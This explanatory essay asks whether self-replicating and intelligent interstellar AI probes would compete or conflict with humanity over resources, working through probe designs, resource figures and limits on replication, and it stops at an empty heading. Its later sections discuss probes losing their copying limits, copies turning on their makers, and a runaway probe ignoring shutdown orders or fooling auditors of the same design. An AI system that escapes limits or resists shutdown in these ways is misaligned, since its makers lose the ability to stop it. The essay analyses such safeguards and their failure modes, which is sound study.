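# Would interstellar AI probes compete with humanity for resources, and is partnership or conflict likelier?

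## What an interstellar AI probe is, and what competition, conflict and partnership mean

An interstellar AI probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that travels from one star to another and makes its own decisions when it arrives. Nobody has ever found one, and humanity cannot yet build one, but engineers and astronomers have been designing them on paper since 1960, in enough detail to give masses, speeds and building times. Those designs are a starting point for asking whether a probe would need the same metal, fuel and sunlight as humanity, and whether a meeting would end in partnership, conflict or neither. The civilization that builds and sends a probe (its makers, from here on) could be an alien one or our own.

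### Three designs

The oldest design for an interstellar probe began as an alternative to interstellar radio transmission. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed listening for alien transmissions near 1,420 MHz, and the astronomer Frank Drake began building equipment to do it. Ronald Bracewell, who worked on radio astronomy at Stanford, thought this was unlikely to succeed. In *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, Bracewell (1960) reasoned that the nearest advanced civilization is probably at least 100 light-years away, with about a thousand plausible stars inside that range. He doubted that it would run a thousand transmitters, each well above a megawatt, for years in case somebody near one of those stars had built a receiver. He thought it would be more sensible for the civilization to send a modest probe to each star.

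Bracewell's probe would orbit in the star's habitable zone (the band of distances where temperatures suit life), run on starlight, and listen for radio transmissions. If it picked one up, it would send the same signal back, so that people on the planet would hear an echo seconds or minutes later. If they repeated the echo, the probe would run some tests and then start its message. It would carry a large store of information and a computer able to hold a conversation. It would not copy itself, and would take almost nothing from the system except starlight.

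A self-replicating probe, also called a von Neumann probe, is a much hungrier thing. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how a machine could copy itself in principle, and the trick is to split the job. One machine, $M_a$, copies a set of instructions $I$ without acting on them. Another, $M_b$, acts on the instructions and builds whatever they describe, which includes both machines. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, write the combined process as

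$$I + M_a + M_b \to I + M_a + M_b.$$

Without the copying step the offspring would come out sterile, since it would have no instructions to pass on.

Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, estimated what building such a probe would require. He enlarged Daedalus, a fusion-driven flyby craft that members of the British Interplanetary Society had designed in the 1970s, into a machine called REPRO. Fully fuelled, REPRO weighs 10.7 million tonnes. It cruises at 12% of the speed of light and reaches Barnard's star, one of the Sun's nearest neighbours, in about fifty years. There it brakes into orbit around a moon of a giant planet and drops a 443-tonne package of robots, called the seed, onto the surface. The seed would need 390,000 years to build a new REPRO directly, so it spends its first 500 years making more machinery, growing into a factory of roughly 350,000 tonnes.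 The factory then builds one new REPRO every 500 years. Nearly all the raw material is fuel, with about 10 million tonnes of helium-3 and deuterium coming from the planet's atmosphere, compared with 560,000 tonnes of everything else.

Freitas said he meant this as a demonstration of plausibility, not a blueprint. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) describes a group of machines: robots that survey and gather material, a slow assembler that refines it, and a large factory that the assembler eventually builds. Only the whole group can copy itself. Both accounts differ from the common picture of a self-replicating probe that drifts up to an asteroid and divides like a bacterium.

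Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, started from the computer, about which Bracewell and Freitas had said fairly little. Hein assumed that the probe needs as much computing power as a human brain, taken to be $10^{20}$ operations per second. If hardware trends continue to about 2050, that computer would weigh 40 tonnes. It would need another 100 tonnes of solar cells to power it and 100 tonnes of radiators to cool it, because in a vacuum heat can leave only as radiation. The remaining parts bring the total to 260 tonnes, and Hein expected dozens of tonnes to suffice by 2060. The computer draws about 100 megawatts, so Hein would switch it off between the stars and turn it on near the destination star, where power is plentiful. These estimates depend on the hardware trend holding for decades and on a guess about how much computing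 a mind requires. Hein also thought that human-level AI was still decades off, which already looks too cautious; *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) allows that it may arrive before 2030.

How a probe of this third kind would use its intelligence depends on its job, and Hein and Baxter distinguish four. An Explorer carries out a science programme that its makers fixed before launch. A Philosopher devises its own programme and may build copies of itself to send to other stars. A Founder builds habitats or reworks a planet so that people can follow. An Ambassador handles first contact. The job matters a good deal for competition over resources, because an Explorer needs little once it has arrived, while a Founder is designed to use the same resources that settlers would.

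### Why the first visitor would probably be a machine

The main reason to send a machine instead of a crew is distance. The astronomer Seth Shostak, quoted in Stranger Dimensions' *Seth Shostak* (2021), points out that Proxima Centauri, the nearest star beyond the Sun, is 25 trillion miles away and that our fastest rockets would take 75,000 years to get there. A crew would have to bring air, food, medicine and a way to raise and teach each new generation. A machine needs none of these and, as The Space Review notes, can shut down for long stretches and restart when conditions call for it.

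Hein puts the threshold at about 100 tonnes of ship per human traveller and cites an estimate that a viable colony needs at least 20,000 people. At those figures, the human expedition would weigh about two million tonnes, compared with 260 tonnes for the machine. Living travellers remain possible. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) describes a 1980s proposal for "interstellar nomads" who would live in habitats made from comets and take around 100,000 years to make a crossing. They would tend to arrive after the machines.

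Distance also limits how closely a probe's makers can direct it. A probe at Proxima would wait more than eight years for a reply from Earth, and one 100 light-years out would wait two centuries. Today's planetary rovers stop when they meet something unexpected and wait for orders. Hein and Baxter observe that an interstellar craft cannot work that way, so its makers must either build in the judgement beforehand or accept very slow and stupid behaviour. A probe parked in the Solar System, however, would be only minutes or hours away by radio, as Centauri Dreams' *Thinking About Bracewell Probes* (2026) points out, so humans could talk with it in close to real time even though its distant makers could not.

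Some writers go further and expect the makers to be machines too. The astronomer Martin Rees, in Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic*, argues that any alien intelligence we detect will very likely be artificial, because the period in which technology overtakes biology is very short on the relevant timescales. *Blink and you'll miss it* likewise calls it reasonable to assume that any existing aliens have already changed from biological to artificial. This may be right, but it extrapolates from a single civilization, ours, that has not yet made that change. The case for expecting a machine visitor doesn't depend on it, because biological makers would face the same distances and have the same reasons to send hardware.

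### Speed, time and energy

Barlow assumes a cruising speed of 1% of the speed of light. This is cautious, since many proposals for exploring the Galaxy assume 10% and REPRO would reach 12%. It is still nearly 180 times the speed of the rockets in Shostak's comparison. At 1% of light speed, a probe would travel 100 light-years in 10,000 years. It would cross the Galaxy's disk, about 100,000 light-years wide, in 10 million years, which is about a thousandth of the Galaxy's age of around 10 billion years.

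Stopping to build copies along the way costs surprisingly little time. Barlow gives the speed of the exploration front as

$$v_e = \frac{v_p}{1 + v_p T_R / h_m},$$

where $v_p$ is the speed of a single probe, $T_R$ the time it spends building its successors, and $h_m$ the length of each hop. With 1% of light speed, 1,000 years and 100 light-years, the front moves at ten elevenths of the probe's own speed. The probes spend most of their time travelling, so a slow factory hardly matters. The physicist Frank Tipler, who brought self-replicating probes into the debate about alien life in 1980, allowed much longer, about 300 million years for the whole Galaxy according to Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes*. Even that is only 3% of the Galaxy's age, which is why Tipler thought that alien probes, if there were any, should already be here.

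The energy looks modest too, at least for something small. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10 kg probe at 1% of light speed. Its kinetic energy is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{13}\ \text{J} \approx 12.5\ \text{GWh},$$

or what a one-gigawatt power station produces in half a day. The same sum for Hein's 260-tonne craft gives about 325 TWh, roughly 1% of the electricity that the world generates in a year.

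These figures are minimums because they leave out losses at launch and braking, and a probe must stop to build anything. REPRO, which travels much faster and carries all its own fuel, needs a departure mass of more than 10,000 tonnes for every tonne of payload that ends up in orbit at the destination. A craft that could brake against the star's light or magnetic field would need far less fuel.

### Their probe and ours

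Alien and human probes raise different problems, and the arguments about them draw on different evidence. If the probe is alien, humanity has no say in its goals and can only choose how to respond. The probe may be far older than our species, and its makers may be gone. Bracewell considered a case in which civilizations are rare and last on average only 500 years past our present stage, which would put the nearest one 2,000 light-years away. A probe travelling from there at 1% of light speed would take 200,000 years to reach us, so its makers would almost certainly be gone by then and humanity would have to deal with the probe itself. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, concluded that a non-copying probe in the Solar System would most likely have come from within about 1,000 light-years, and a self-copying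 one from well outside that radius.

If humans build the probe, they choose its goals, or try to, and can decide not to launch it. Barlow names two technologies that humanity lacks: an engine that reaches about 1% of light speed, and an AI system that can copy itself from the materials in most star systems. He expected both within a few hundred years. Such dates are uncertain. Bracewell thought humanity would probably send probes to nearby stars before 2000, and the hope at Centauri Dreams is now for one by 2100. The order in which the two technologies arrive may matter more. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) treats self-replication as a near-term human capability that could come before interstellar flight. If it does, the first self-copying machines to use the Solar System's ore would be made by humans. Freitas suggested testing REPRO in the Solar System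 first, but listed as a drawback that it would consume part of the system.

### Competition, conflict, partnership and indifference

People use these words loosely, and much of the disagreement about probes comes from sliding between them.

Competition means that two parties want the same rival resource and there is not enough for both. A resource is rival if one party's use makes it unavailable to the other. A tonne of ore and a watt of sunlight are rival, but a mathematical proof is not, because the probe could send it to us and still have it. Conflict means that one party harms or coerces the other to get its way. Partnership is lasting cooperation from which both gain, so a single exchange of greetings doesn't qualify. Indifference means not caring whether the other is helped or harmed. An indifferent probe could be lethal if it needed something that humans use, but it could remain harmless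 for a million years if it didn't.

Barlow supplies an example of competition without conflict. A probe from one civilization arrives in a system where another has already built. It has had to brake from 1% of light speed, which makes it easy to spot, and it arrives short of fuel, so the residents could quarantine it. Both sides want the system. They might nonetheless negotiate, at length, and agree on a boundary between their zones. (If the residents actually used the quarantine to extract terms, that would be coercion, and so conflict.)

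Freitas describes the opposite case, in which conflict arises without scarcity. A single REPRO in the Solar System would take almost nothing from humanity, because a typical giant planet's atmosphere holds enough fusion fuel for some $10^{13}$ of them. Yet Freitas thought that people would probably try to destroy or disable a machine that landed on one of Jupiter's moons and began reproducing without permission.

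Hein and Baxter's use of "competitive" can mislead here because it need not mean strict competition, which in game theory requires that one side's gain be the other's loss. They model contact as a game in which each side has a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. The game is cooperative if the functions are identical and competitive or mixed if they differ. Since the range of possible reward functions is vast, they conclude that an encounter between a human probe and an alien intelligence is very likely not cooperative. But a baker and a customer also have different reward functions, and both can gain from a sale. Hein and Baxter accept that misaligned values need not lead to harm.

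### What the pessimist has to show

Somebody who expects a probe and humanity to fight over resources needs four claims to hold together:

1. Their needs overlap, so that the probe wants some of the rival resources that humans want.
2. Those resources are scarce, meaning that there is too little for both within reach and in the time that matters.
3. The probe has insufficient regard for humans, and so does not hold back or share on their account.
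4. It has no better option than force. Trading, waiting or going elsewhere would all cost it more.

Each link is tested separately below. All four must hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each link had a 50% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 6% chance, and at 90% each it would have about a 66% chance. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities. The same four claims can also be made with the roles reversed, so that humans take resources from the probes.

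A broken chain would guarantee neither peace nor partnership. In Freitas's story, the first two links are missing, but people attack anyway, out of fear or a sense of trespass. A probe that needed nothing from humans might have no reason to deal with them.

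## What a probe would use and what humanity needs

A probe's needs would overlap with ours, as the pessimist first claims. A probe that builds things needs energy, metals, fuel, volatiles (substances such as water and carbon dioxide that evaporate easily), a place to work and a way to shed heat. People need the same things, except that nobody yet uses fusion fuel for power. It is much harder to show that these resources are scarce, because the Solar System holds enough of most of them for both parties to take what they want for a very long time. However, some of the best supplies lie in a few small places.

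### Fuel and power

Even helium-3, which looks like the resource most likely to run short, is plentiful in Jupiter's atmosphere compared with what a starship would need. This light form of helium is very rare on Earth, and a fusion starship of the Daedalus type would burn it as fuel. Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, gives the figures in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*. The original flyby design needs $2 \times 10^7$ kg. Adding a stage that brakes at the destination multiplies this by 38, to about $7.6 \times 10^8$ kg. The upper tenth of Jupiter's atmosphere contains $7 \times 10^{20}$ kg, so one braking starship would take roughly one part in $10^{12}$.

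Human demand would hardly change this. If people burned helium-3 with deuterium at perfect efficiency, about 1,100 tonnes a year would supply all the energy humanity now uses. The starship's load would meet that demand for about 700 years, and Jupiter has enough for both until long after the Sun has died. The load would matter much more if it came from the Moon, whose soil holds about a million tonnes of helium-3 by the usual estimates, because one braking starship would take most of it.

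A probe in a hurry might also take far more material from a system than a patient one on the same mission. Ellery reckons that a thousand 100-tonne flying robots would need 20 years to collect the flyby craft's fuel, which implies about 760 years for the braking version. He would cut the braking version's time to six months by building 1.5 million robots. Together they would weigh 150 million tonnes, nearly 270 times the mass of Freitas's REPRO without its fuel.

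To power factories on the ground, Ellery prefers nuclear fission with thorium, partly because fusion fuels are exotic and scarce. His example starts with one 10-tonne factory module on the Moon. After 13 generations, or 6.5 years, there would be 1.5 million modules in a kilometre-wide band around the rims of three lunar plains. That count requires each module to build two more every six months and keep running, so that the total triples each time ($3^{13}$ is about 1.6 million, while doubling would give only 8,192). Together the modules would produce 90 million tonnes of goods a year, more than his figure of 68 million tonnes for American raw steel output in 2024. They would use 3 terawatts of electricity, nearly as much as the world consumes. This would take almost 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year, and the lunar crust holds about $10^{13}$ tonnes, enough for 2.5 billion years. Nobody has built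 such a module, and the six-month cycle is an assumption.

Sunlight is more plentiful still. The Sun puts out $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ W, and humanity uses about $2 \times 10^{13}$ W. At Earth's distance from the Sun, Hein's 100-megawatt computer could run on a square of ordinary solar panels 700 metres on a side. Sunlight that a probe collects is unavailable to anyone else, but nearly all sunlight misses every planet, and Earth catches less than a billionth of it.

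### Metals, volatiles and the best ground

REPRO's 560,000 tonnes of hardware has about the same mass as a rocky asteroid 70 metres across. The main asteroid belt contains about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ tonnes of rock and metal. If Freitas's factory had built a probe every 500 years since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, it would have used about 74 billion tonnes, or one part in 30 million of the belt.

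Asteroids supply iron, nickel and cobalt as ready-made alloy, along with carbon, nitrogen, sulphur and water. The Kuiper belt and the Oort cloud, beyond Neptune, hold enormous amounts of frozen volatiles. Ellery thinks a probe would mostly leave those alone because sunlight there is too weak to heat a furnace.

A probe that builds homes for settlers needs much more material. Ellery estimates that the whole lunar industry would take 160 years to build one O'Neill colony, a large habitat for people in open space. At 90 million tonnes a year, that is 14 billion tonnes, or about 26,000 times the mass of REPRO's hardware. The belt still has enough mass for more than a hundred million such habitats.

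Shortages would start at particular sites. Ellery proposes building the factories on the Moon and bringing asteroid metal to them, because no single asteroid has all the necessary materials and loose material is hard to handle in almost no gravity. The Moon has little carbon, only about 100 parts per million. Thorium averages 1 to 2 parts per million across the surface but reaches about 7 around Oceanus Procellarum, a dark plain on the near side. Related deposits hold 180 parts per million of neodymium, a metal used in strong magnets, while carbon-rich asteroids have less than 8. Human miners would probably choose the same ground, and the richest thorium deposits are too small to supply everyone, although the Moon as a whole has enough.

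Ellery advises any probe that finds inhabitants to leave exotic and scarce materials alone, take common rock-forming minerals instead, and compensate the inhabitants for them. Designing a probe around common materials also makes engineering sense, because a self-copying machine has to find all its ingredients at every star where it stops. Ellery suggests redesigning the steel parts of his own reactor to avoid molybdenum and manganese, which are hard to obtain on the Moon. But his factories still need tungsten, nickel and cobalt from metallic asteroids.

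The capacity to get rid of waste heat is limited on a planet's surface but not in open space. Some writers have suggested that machine civilizations would migrate to the cold outskirts of the Galaxy to compute more efficiently, but Ellery replies that a radiator can face the 3-kelvin background of deep space from anywhere. Earth absorbs about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ W of sunlight, and machines on the ground that released another 1% of that as waste heat would warm the planet by about 0.7 °C, before any feedback from clouds or ice. That much heat is 60 times humanity's present energy use, a level we would reach in about 140 years at 3% annual growth, even without a probe.

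### Why a probe might leave Earth alone

In *MAD with aliens?*, Korhonen (2013) argues that a civilization capable of large-scale interstellar travel must already know how to recycle nearly everything it uses, and that recycling at home would take less energy and carry less risk than raiding an inhabited planet. Even if it did settle in an inhabited system, it might well prefer the asteroid belts and gas giants to the inner planets.

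Earth's gravity is a weaker reason than it seems for a probe to get its materials elsewhere. Lifting a kilogram clear of Earth takes at least 63 megajoules, compared with less than 3 from the Moon and about 0.1 from Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. But accelerating the same kilogram to 1% of the speed of light takes $4.5 \times 10^{12}$ J, about 70,000 times as much as lifting it off Earth, so a probe capable of interstellar travel could easily supply the energy to leave Earth. Jupiter, where Ellery would send robots for fuel, has a gravity well 28 times as deep as Earth's.

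The main reason for a probe not to mine Earth is that it could get almost all of the same materials elsewhere without anyone objecting. Ore may be an exception, because water and geological activity have concentrated many metals on Earth into veins that the Moon and the asteroids probably lack. A probe designed to use common rock would not need these veins, but one that used a lot of molybdenum might.

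The case against conflict over resources assumes that a visitor's needs are modest. Korhonen makes an exception for a civilization that expands exponentially, which could strip one star system after another, though he doubts that our Galaxy contains one because we would probably have seen its work. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, expect a long-lived civilization to be sustainable, in which case it may not need Earth's resources. But it could also expand as fast as sustainability allows. They think that such a "maximally expansive" civilization would probably consume everything on Earth and destroy humanity if we got in the way. The risk from any visitor therefore depends on how fast it is growing, even if it is sustainable.

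### What growth does to a large supply

Suppose that an industry starts at humanity's present power use and keeps doubling until it takes the Sun's entire output. The number of doublings is

$$\log_2 \frac{3.8 \times 10^{26}\ \text{W}}{2 \times 10^{13}\ \text{W}} \approx 44.$$

At 3% annual growth, one doubling takes 23.4 years and 44 doublings take about 1,030 years. At one doubling every six months, 44 doublings take 22 years. The industry's starting size makes little difference, since one a thousand times smaller needs only ten more doublings.

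The shortage would also come on suddenly. If the industry grew 3% a year, it would still be leaving 99% of the sunlight unused about 155 years before it used all of it, and half unused 23 years before. For nearly nine centuries, anyone looking at the unused share could correctly conclude that there was plenty for all.

The 22-year figure is only a calculation. It leaves out the time needed to haul material across the Solar System, and metal would run short before sunlight did. The entire asteroid belt, spread into a shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance, would make a film of about 8.5 grams per square metre, a tenth of the weight of office paper. To capture all the sunlight, an industry would probably have to use material from the planets. In theory, it might reach that point quickly. If Ellery's lunar factories kept tripling every six months after reaching 1.5 million, they would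 outweigh the asteroid belt in less than twelve more years.

Expanding to other stars would only briefly delay the point at which an exponentially growing civilization runs out of resources. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the distance travelled, and exponential growth eventually outpaces that. Ellery cites a calculation known as the light cage, in which such a civilization exhausts its resources and collapses within 8,000 years. It spreads no farther than 300 light-years, even if its ships approach the speed of light.

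Growth can stop. Human population growth is already slowing, and Ellery cites a projection that the population will peak at about 10 billion around 2080. Energy use per person could level off too. Ellery also argues that a self-copying probe has little reason to fill up a system. Any ordinary star system contains far more material than the probe needs to reproduce, so it would do better to copy itself and move on than to stay and multiply. If limits on copying hold, a visiting probe need not compete with humanity for anything, except perhaps a few good sites. But any industry, human or alien, that stays in one system and keeps growing must eventually compete with everyone else there.

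### Harm without taking anything

A machine can also do damage without competing for anything humans use. Baum and colleagues use the term "mechanical harm" for one version of this, where extraterrestrials might crush us by accident while doing something unrelated. They compare it to people wiping out species they didn't know were there.

Shade is the simplest example. A swarm of solar collectors inside Earth's orbit, spread evenly around the Sun, could catch 1% of its light and leave the other 99% free for others to use. Earth would still lose 1% of its sunlight and cool by about 0.7 °C, again before any feedback.

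Moving the collectors farther out would stop them from shading Earth, but they would heat it instead. They must eventually radiate away the energy they absorb, and some of it would go inwards. A complete shell of dark collectors at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, radiating equally from both faces, would give Earth about as much heat as the Sun does. Doubling the planet's heat supply in this way would raise its temperature by around 50 °C.

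Fast objects are dangerous well before anyone builds on that scale. Korhonen calculates that a one-tonne object at 10% of the speed of light carries the energy of 107 million tonnes of TNT, about twice that of the largest nuclear weapon ever exploded. A Daedalus-type craft that hit Earth at 12% of light speed would release the energy of about 145 billion tonnes, more than 20 times his figure for the world's nuclear stockpile. By his rough estimate, a telescope like Hubble might detect the craft's heat 12 to 24 hours before impact. A software error could cause such a collision without any hostile intent. A probe that brakes successfully is much less of a threat, and so is a slow one. At 1% of light speed, the same one-tonne object carries a hundredth of the energy, though that is still about a million tonnes of TNT.

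Probes could also compete with humanity by claiming valuable sites. A mine on the richest lunar deposit, or a relay in the most useful orbit, may use very little material and still keep everyone else out. The first machines to arrive could settle who gets the good sites long before any resource became scarce overall.

### Machine industry in the Solar System

People are now planning machine industry in space on a scale that makes some of these problems practical. In *To ODC or not to ODC*, Christensen and Shi (2026) describe how orbital data centres, satellites that carry AI computers and run on sunlight, moved from the margins of the space industry to become a key trend in the first half of 2026. The main attraction is cheap energy. Solar panels in the right orbits get stronger, steadier light than panels on the ground, as Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026)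 explains, and their owners currently avoid the permitting delays that hold up projects on Earth. But NSDPI's *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a University of Virginia report, finds that orbital centres remain more expensive than ground-based ones in the near term. It also describes China's Three Body Computing Constellation as part of a military and intelligence strategy, so cost may not decide whether such centres are built.

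The largest plan for orbital data centers is SpaceX's Starmind. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio frequencies in the United States, authorized up to a million of its satellites. The approval carries conditions, and the commission deferred part of the application (EconoTimes, 2026, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital*). Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit between 500 and 1,002 km up (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX must launch one by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Of the nine companies with such plans, five are American and need the FCC's permission, which only SpaceX has so far.

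These machines will not use up the sunlight. Ivliev gives an average of about 120 kW of computing for SpaceX's first design, so a million satellites would draw 120 GW, which is 0.6% of humanity's power use and about three parts in $10^{16}$ of the Sun's output. Crowding is a problem in the orbits that follow the line between day and night, where a satellite has the Sun in view almost all the time, and Smith calls the risk of collisions there real. The FCC's deadlines partly address the problem of claims by stopping companies from holding frequencies they never use.

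It is less clear which regulator should handle the side effects. Critics worry about how so many satellites will affect the upper atmosphere when they burn up at the end of their lives, and the American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by what the approval would mean for telescopes. The FCC ruled that harm to the environment and to astronomy lies outside its jurisdiction. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition* (2026) had argued in March that American environmental review does not cover operations solely in space, and that other agencies already examine the launches. The astronomers object that no other licensing agency can consider their concerns.

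Ivliev describes a longer-range SpaceX roadmap that goes from about 1 GW of new orbital computing a year by the end of 2027 to 1 TW a year within several years after that. With satellites of the first design, a terawatt a year would mean launching more than 8 million annually, eight times the total number the FCC has authorized. Beyond that, the company imagines factories on the Moon that make solar panels and radiators from local material, and an electromagnetic launcher that would send up 500 to 1,000 TW of satellites a year. The upper figure would add 50 times humanity's present power use every year. Ivliev treats these as commercial ambitions, not proven engineering. That seems right, because the constellation's first legal deadline, in 2033, requires only one satellite.

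If anything like this happens, human companies and countries will be the first to compete for the best orbits and lunar deposits. Ellery warns that a superintelligence able to act in the physical world could also compete for resources, and takes this as a reason to industrialize space soon. On Earth, AI data centres already compete with phone and computer makers for memory chips. So far prices have determined who gets the chips, with data centres buying much of the supply and everyone else paying more.

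## Whether probes would multiply without limit or turn from their makers

The Solar System could supply a million self-copying probes without leaving anyone short of resources. Competition with humanity therefore depends largely on whether the probes stop copying themselves and whether the copies keep their makers' goals. Astronomers began arguing about this in the early 1980s, as part of a debate over whether aliens exist.

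### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

Self-copying probes were central to Frank Tipler's argument in his 1980 paper *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist*. A civilization would need a "self-reproducing universal constructor", which he defined, as quoted in Universe Today, as a machine that can make any device, given the materials and a program. The makers would pay only for the first few probes, enough to be confident that one would copy itself, and the copies would build the others. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes his suggestion that a probe might announce itself by putting a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across in orbit around the inhabited planet. Nobody has seen anything of the kind, and since the probes had had ample time to arrive, Tipler concluded that nobody had ever sent any.

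Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, estimated how many probes ought to be in the Solar System by now:

$$N_r = N_s \cdot f_r \cdot n_r \cdot G_r$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of societies that have ever arisen in the Galaxy, counting colonies, $f_r$ is the fraction that send self-copying probes, $n_r$ is the number of missions each one sends, and $G_r$ is the share of the Galaxy that a mission reaches. Wiley's lowest guesses (100,000 societies, a tenth of them sending one mission each, and each mission reaching 1% of the Galaxy) give 100 probes. His highest give 100 billion. But nobody knows $N_s$, and if there have only ever been ten societies, his other low guesses give 0.01 probes.

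Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in 1983 with *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. They thought it self-centred to conclude that humanity is alone. Wiley reports that they explained the absence of probes by arguing that a wise and cautious civilization would never build self-replicating ones, because a mutation might lead the copies to wipe out their makers, or to keep copying until they had turned all the matter in the Galaxy into probes. Readers of *Physics Today* had raised similar fears the year before. According to a summary in Science Frontiers, some of their letters warned that the machines would be ravenous and might turn on humans as unnecessary competitors. One correspondent described man as a self-reproducing, energy-hungry machine with a tendency to explore that had already invaded Earth.

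Freitas's probe, REPRO, shows how quickly the copies could mount up. Fully fuelled, it weighs 10.7 million tonnes, and the Galaxy's stars weigh very roughly $2 \times 10^{38}$ tonnes, so

$$\log_2 \frac{2 \times 10^{38}}{1.07 \times 10^{7}} \approx 104$$

doublings would turn one into the other. At a thousand years per doubling, that is 104,000 years. It couldn't really happen so fast, because the probes would need far longer than that just to cross the Galaxy, and nobody knows how a machine would take a star apart. But a lineage that stayed in the Solar System could turn the whole asteroid belt into REPRO hardware in 42 doublings. The fear of a devoured Galaxy is far-fetched on any short timescale, while the fear of a stripped planetary system is not.

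The weaker part of the reply is the claim that everybody would be wise. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objects that civilizations are not unified, and that with advanced enough technology a few individuals could launch a fleet regardless of the law. Even if each civilization has a 99% chance of refusing forever, the chance that all of them refuse is about 90% for ten civilizations and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. So voluntary restraint can explain the missing probes only if civilizations are rare, or if something pushes them all towards the same choice. Ellery (2022), in *Self replicating probes in SETI*, judges that neither side clearly won the debate.

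### Whether limits on copying would hold

Tipler had conceded in his original paper that mutation was dangerous. He answered, and Wiley develops the point, that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight, so they can design a machine whose faulty copies never work at all. One way is a checksum, a short number calculated from the instructions that almost always changes if they do. A new probe with the wrong checksum doesn't start. If the checksum is 256 bits long, about one random error in $10^{77}$ will go undetected. Error-correcting codes can also repair the damage, because they store enough redundant information to reconstruct the original. Wiley gives the example of ordinary computer memory, which leaks charge and must refresh every bit thousands of times a second, yet hardly ever makes an undetected error.

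He also compares runaway replication to cancer. To explore the Galaxy, probes would have to copy themselves about $10^{11}$ times, roughly once per star, while the cells in a human body divide about $10^{16}$ times in a lifetime. If probes copied themselves only as safely as cells do, the risk of a runaway lineage anywhere in the Galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer.

The comparison with cancer offers limited reassurance, because human cells inherit defences that natural selection has refined over hundreds of millions of years, whereas the makers of a new probe could test only a few copies before launch. A tumour also usually dies with its patient, but a runaway lineage of probes would have no host whose death could end it. The comparison still helps to show how reliable the copying must be. Barlow's plan, in which probes explore the Galaxy under direction from Earth,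 needs about $4 \times 10^{11}$ factories. To keep the chance of even one runaway below 1%, the chance at each copying has to be below 1 in 40 trillion. Barlow suggests that once the first million or so systems have been explored, most stars should get only a scout that cannot reproduce. That would cut the number of full copies by a factor of about a thousand and relax the requirement to 1 in 40 billion.

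Random damage is probably the easiest part of the problem. An error-correcting code preserves the program exactly as written, including its mistakes, so if the rule that limits copying has a loophole, every probe in the Galaxy will inherit it. The code also doesn't help when the hardware that does the checking is faulty.

Another safeguard is to limit the number of generations. Ellery has designed a counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides until it can no longer divide. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022) describes how the counter degrades the probe's computer memory once it reaches the limit, while a virus-like routine corrupts any neural networks the probe tries to make. The editorial notes that cancers sometimes get round the biological limit, and that a probe would need several more layers of protection that nobody has yet explored.

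The number of probes depends heavily on how many generations their makers set the counter to allow. The editorial gives Ellery's estimate that probes could settle the Galaxy in 24 generations, with each one building at most 48 offspring. If that means every probe builds two offspring per generation, the population triples each time and reaches $3^{24}$, or about 280 billion, roughly one probe per star. If the counter stuck for ten more generations, it would allow 59,000 times as many. Barlow's slower plan takes about 1,000 generations, and a limit that high would barely restrain growth, since even two offspring per factory would permit about $10^{301}$ copies. His plan instead limits numbers by having neighbouring colonies coordinate and send only about one probe to each star. That rule would need at least as much protection as the counter.

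Barlow also proposes that the colonies nearest Earth ask every hundred years, "Shall we continue?" If a thousand years pass without a positive reply, they tell the rest to build no more probes, which is the safe default. An order to stop could catch up with the expansion even over long distances, because radio travels 110 times as fast as Barlow's exploration front. If the order were sent from 1,000 light-years behind the front, it would arrive after the front had moved only 9 light-years farther. Ivliev likewise proposes slow copying within set bounds, with local audits and conditions under which a probe must shut down. His population reaches between a million and a billion probes within a few million years, and he assumes that the makers could still switch off any of them. But a probe that has lost its limits may also have lost the part that obeys a shutdown order, and an auditor of the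 same design may have the same fault.

Suppose one lineage loses its limit on copying while $10^{11}$ obedient probes have stopped copying themselves at their stars. If the runaway lineage doubles every 1,000 years, it will outnumber all the others after 37 doublings, or about 37,000 years, and a single asteroid belt has enough metal for it to do this without leaving its home system. Hester (2016) argues in *Waiting for Skynet* that the machines that fill a galaxy will be those that reproduce most prolifically, and that one irresponsible maker is enough to start the process. In a large enough population, we can infer little from the average probe's good behaviour about which kind will be most common later.

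The obedient majority could fight back, however, and their success would depend on how fast the runaway copied itself. A probe 100 light-years away would need about 10,100 years to see the trouble and get there at 1% of light speed. By then the runaway would have made about a thousand copies, which a well-prepared expedition might be able to handle. Against lunar factories like those Ellery imagines, which triple every six months, no help from another star could arrive in time, so the guards would have to be in the same system already.

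### Predators and prey

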